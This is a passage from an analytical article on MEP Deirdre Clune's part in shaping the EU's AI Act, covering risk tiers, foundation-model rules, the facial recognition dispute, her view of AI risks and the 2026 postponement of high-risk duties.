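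| Duties scaled to risk, possible bans (55) | Bans on some kinds of manipulation, on social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, on live biometric identification by police in public places |
| Sandboxes (59) | Sandboxes run by public authorities, with priority for small providers |
| Limits on burdens (17 and 58) | Lower assessment fees for small providers, and AI checks built into existing product safety checks |
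| Burden of proof (65) | Nothing, as the Commission left liability to separate laws |

The Commission came closest to Clune's requests on disclosure. It used more than two risk classes, as she had asked, but still separated the high-risk group sharply from the rest and placed nearly all the duties on it. It identified most of that group from a list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it did consider how people would use a system. The largest gaps were on redress and liability, where other members had added the requests to the resolution or at least made them specific.

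### What the dates allow

The plenary vote cannot have influenced the proposal, because it came a month later. The resolution was out of date in one respect, because Parliament was still asking the Commission to develop a framework it had already published. MEPs welcomed the 2020 white paper but did not mention the new proposal.

The committee voted a week before the Commission released its proposal, which was too late for the Commission to rework a long legal text. Its officials could have read Clune's draft and the amendments in January or February, but similarities between the two texts would not show that they borrowed from it. Clune and the Commission were both working from the white paper, which already favoured a risk-based law with human oversight.

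Clune's report was one of several attempts by Parliament to advise the Commission on AI. IEU Monitoring, a news service on EU affairs, lists it with others on military uses, education and policing. Parliament had already adopted detailed recommendations for laws on AI ethics and on liability in October 2020, and the Commission cited those resolutions when it presented the AI Act. If MEPs influenced the proposal, it was more likely through those resolutions than through Clune's report.

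The EU did change its liability rules after the report. In 2024 it replaced its 1985 directive with one that counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases that are too technical for the injured person to prove. This is close to what paragraph 65 asked for, but Parliament's liability resolution of October 2020 came before the report, and the idea of changing the burden of proof was not originally Clune's.

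The Commission and the national governments learned from the vote in May that most MEPs would accept a risk-based law on AI. They learned much less about MEPs' views on facial recognition, which Parliament had avoided by leaving out Kolaja's ban. Facial recognition became one of the hardest questions in the negotiations on the AI Act.

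## What part did she play in the EU's AI Act, and how did she see the risks of AI?

Clune negotiated the AI Act as one of the EPP Group's two shadow rapporteurs. IMCO and the civil liberties committee shared the file. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the S&D, led the work as rapporteur for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, did so for the civil liberties committee. The EPP Group's *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023) says that Clune negotiated in IMCO and Axel Voss, a German MEP, in the civil liberties committee. Parltrack's *7 Shadow reports of Deirdre CLUNE* includes the Act. She also followed the environment committee's opinion on it for her group.

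Her party colleagues in the EPP Group's Irish delegation later called her "lead lawmaker for the drafting" of the Act in a press release, *World's first rules governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but that role belonged to Benifei and Tudorache. A newspaper article under her name the same month more accurately called her the EPP's lead negotiator, though she shared that job with Voss.

### The four tiers of risk

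The final Act keeps the four risk tiers that the Commission proposed. It bans uses in the first tier, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score. Companies may sell systems in the second, high-risk tier, such as recruitment software or AI used as a safety part in a product, only if the systems meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight. The third tier, which includes chatbots, mainly carries disclosure duties. The great majority of uses fall in the fourth tier and carry almost no new duties.

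Foundation models, large AI models on which other companies can build many products, do not fit this scheme well because they have no single use. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models and gives them a separate chapter. The duties attached to them depend on what they can do, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### The definition of AI

The two committees debated the rapporteurs' draft on 11 May 2022. Tudorache wanted the broadest possible definition of AI, because a narrow one would leave some systems unregulated. Clune replied that people in industry and universities found the interpretation complicated, and asked for a review. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* reports the exchange.

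A year earlier, she had called for a broad definition in her own resolution. She had not necessarily changed her mind, since a definition can be both broad and clear. The Commission's list of techniques was hard to apply because it included statistics, so a firm selling ordinary sales-forecasting software might have needed a lawyer to find out whether the Act covered the product.

MEPs proposed more than 3,300 changes by the 1 June deadline, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022). Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 491 under Voss's name. A year later Parliament had settled on a definition of AI close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The definition is based on what a system produces, such as predictions or recommendations, and does not list techniques. Clune welcomed it as a sign that Europe wanted to work with other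 countries. Tudorache said that all the political groups had agreed to it, so Clune got her review, though probably not through her efforts alone.

### Who proposed the rules for foundation models?

Clune claimed the most influence for her own group, the EPP, on 11 May 2023, the day of the committee vote. She said that the EPP had wanted "from the start" to deal with the risks of foundation models, and that she was extremely pleased to see its proposal in the final text. As she described it, the proposal consisted of clear rules for the models and a way to share information along the "value chain", the companies between a model's developer and its final user.

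The second part mattered most to small firms. If a start-up in Cork builds a recruitment tool on a large American model, it has to answer for the tool's quality and fairness, because the tool is high-risk. But the start-up did not train the model and cannot check the training data unless the developer cooperates. Without a duty on the developer, the start-up would carry most of the legal risk despite having the least information.

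The rapporteurs' statements give her claim some support. Tudorache told the committees in May 2022 that companies selling general-purpose systems "need not worry" and would bear no regulatory burden, so strict rules for such models were not part of his original plan, and other members had room to push for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, months after the deadline for amendments. In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Tudorache admitted that generative AI had taken him by surprise.

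But he also said there was "overwhelming consensus" among the groups on the new rules, and he did not single out the EPP. Benifei, who presented the chapter on systems like ChatGPT as one of Parliament's main improvements, did not single it out either. In March 2024 the commissioner responsible, Thierry Breton, called the rules an initiative of Parliament and thanked the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs together. Clune can fairly claim a share of that credit. The EPP may well have been early with the idea of sharing information, which she raised again in the plenary debate, but several groups contributed to the chapter as a whole.

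The committee text would require developers of foundation models to document their work and to assess and reduce risks. Those who failed to do so could be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover. Developers whose models generate text or images would also have to tell users that AI had made the content, design the model not to produce illegal material, and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in its training data.

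The committees adopted the report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists only 83 names in favour, including Clune's. In her group, 26 members voted for the report, two Swedish members voted against it, and Andreas Schwab of Germany abstained.

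### The dispute over facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with those of people the police want to find. Even if the police are looking for only one missing child, the system has to scan everyone who walks by, so limiting what police may use it for does not fully answer the objection that it is mass surveillance.

The two committees removed the exceptions from the Commission's proposed ban on police use of live facial recognition. The EPP opposed this, but lost a separate vote on 11 May by 58 to 10, with 36 abstentions. It did obtain a concession that let police, with a judge's approval, run facial recognition on recorded footage after a serious crime.

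The other groups thought the matter was closed, but a week before the plenary vote the EPP proposed amendments to restore the exceptions. This came as a surprise in Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. The amendments would have allowed live recognition to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, and find suspects wanted for serious crimes.

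Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP, argued for live cameras in the debate. He said that 76 percent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. If so, a search of recorded footage that first needs a judge's approval will often come too late. But Lenaers gave no evidence that live cameras had found such children in time. Benifei said that the cameras had no proven benefit for public safety and made more mistakes with women, children and people who are not white.

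Other opponents had different reasons. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian speaking for the S&D, thought that criminals would learn to avoid the cameras and innocent people would suffer. He recalled an American military test in which soldiers evaded an AI system by somersaulting or hiding in cardboard boxes, though that system was meant to detect people, not recognise faces. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists, feared that police would start with terrorists and missing children and gradually move on to other suspects. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, also argued that the EPP should respect the deal the groups had made.

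On 14 June Parliament kept the full ban by 335 votes to 235. It also rejected, by 327 to 233, an EPP paragraph stating that the benefits for safety, especially children's, could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) quotes Benifei on the EPP: "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face."

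Clune had spoken first for the EPP the day before, about foundation models, the definition, sandboxes and the need to label AI-generated content. She did not mention facial recognition, so her speech does not show whether she agreed with her group's amendments. The civil liberties committee handled police powers, and Voss, who negotiated there, had already defended the exceptions in May. Facial recognition was also a sensitive subject in Ireland, where the government, which included Fine Gael, wanted to introduce it for the police. McCourt (2023), in *European Parliament strengthens protection of citizens’ fundamental rights in AI Act vote*, a statement for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, called the committee's ban a blow to that plan.

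Despite the dispute, Parliament adopted its position as a whole by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Four Irish MEPs abstained and the rest voted in favour, according to Newstalk's *EU Parliament votes in favour of regulating AI* (2023).

### The final agreement

Trilogues began that same evening and ended in December 2023 with a session that lasted 38 hours, according to Breton. On facial recognition, the national governments got most of what they wanted. The final Act bans police from using it live in public places, but allows exceptions in much the same cases as the EPP's amendments, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. This outcome was closer to the position of the EPP, which had lost the vote in June, than to that of the majority. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, regretted that Parliament could not win a full ban against the governments' opposition,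 but thought it had added important legal safeguards.

Breton described a two-level compromise on general-purpose models. All developers have transparency duties, and those with the most powerful models, which could cause harm across the whole EU market, have stricter duties. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, would have preferred compulsory testing for every large language model and image generator.

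Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). The two EPP negotiators, Clune and Voss, had sounded quite different in the previous day's debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024). Clune called the adoption "a historic moment" and said the law would provide legal certainty and encourage innovation. Voss thought such a law would suit a leading AI nation, but that Europe was not one. He complained of unclear wording and overlaps with other laws, and wanted guidelines as soon as possible and a lot of help for small firms.

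### Her view of the risks

Clune explained her views most fully that month in an article for The Irish Times. It was an advertising feature, so a client supplied and paid for the text. The newsroom had no part in it and no editor had challenged its arguments, but it is a reliable guide to what she wanted the public to hear. She published the same text in the Irish Examiner as *Regulating artificial intelligence*, and much of its wording also matches the press release that called her lead lawmaker.

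In her article *Regulating artificial intelligence*, Clune wrote that AI was influencing global security, changing the balance of power between countries and "revolutionising the world of work", but she did not say what might go wrong in these areas. The only danger she described there was deception through false stories and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound. Makers of systems that generate such content would have to show clearly that AI had produced it. In the press release, she welcomed the ban on collecting images indiscriminately from the internet to build facial recognition databases.

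In her plenary speech of 12 March, she added unfair bias, social scoring and manipulation. All these are harms that people or companies do to others with AI, or that result from badly made systems. She did not discuss human extinction or people losing control of AI in either of her plenary speeches on the Act, in the article or in the two press releases. She came closest when she told Parliament that the Act "ensures AI serves humanity and not the other way around", but she was talking about the bans on scoring, discrimination and manipulation.

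Both rapporteurs did mention the larger fears about AI. Benifei opened the 2023 debate by noting the warnings about extinction, and said that Europe had been working on risks that already existed. Tudorache went further in 2024, telling MEPs to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans. He said it would raise "even existential questions", and that the Act was only a first answer to them.

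Clune was more interested in getting people to use AI. In the article she argued that people expect AI to be safe, that regulation can ensure this, and that the resulting certainty helps AI spread. She wanted European leaders to do more to promote it in education, health care and the fight against climate change. She pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Meta accepted the need for regulation, though large companies can afford to comply with rules that might put a smaller competitor out of business. Hahn made this point in the March debate, saying that big technology companies would find it easier to manage the Act's bureaucracy and unclear passages.

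The argument about trust is reasonable, since few people would buy an untested medicine. But regulation gives businesses certainty only if they know what they have to do, and on high-risk AI they had to wait much longer than Clune expected.

### The 2026 amendments

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament's research service dates its adoption to 29 May, while the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, places Parliament's vote in June. The main dates changed as follows:

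| Part of the Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
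| Bans added in 2026 | – | 2 December 2026 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but does not specify how companies should measure this. Standards fill in the detail, and a company that follows the official ones can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

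Voss had warned about this in the June 2023 debate, when he said that the standards had to arrive in time. Without them, a large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what the law probably requires, but a small one may have to guess or stay out of the market. Clune had wanted rules that small firms could understand and put into practice, and the delay at least means they do not have to comply before the standards exist. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the amendments also simplify some duties for smaller organisations. But start-ups will wait up to a year longer for the sandboxes she had championed, and job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for protection against bad recruitment software.

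Raposo is less impressed by the changes. She thinks the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay the requirements. The new dates don't make those requirements any lighter. But the amendments also tightened the law by banning AI used to make sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse.

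Clune grew more confident during the negotiations that the Act would set an example. In 2023 she said that it "could become the de facto global approach" to regulating AI, and in March 2024 she wrote that "the rest of the world will have to follow". Other governments can copy the text, but they will not be able to see how its rules for high-risk uses work in practice until December 2027, and the EU's decision to postpone those rules does little to recommend them. Her prediction holds up better for companies, because American and Chinese developers already have to follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models if they want to sell their models in Europe.
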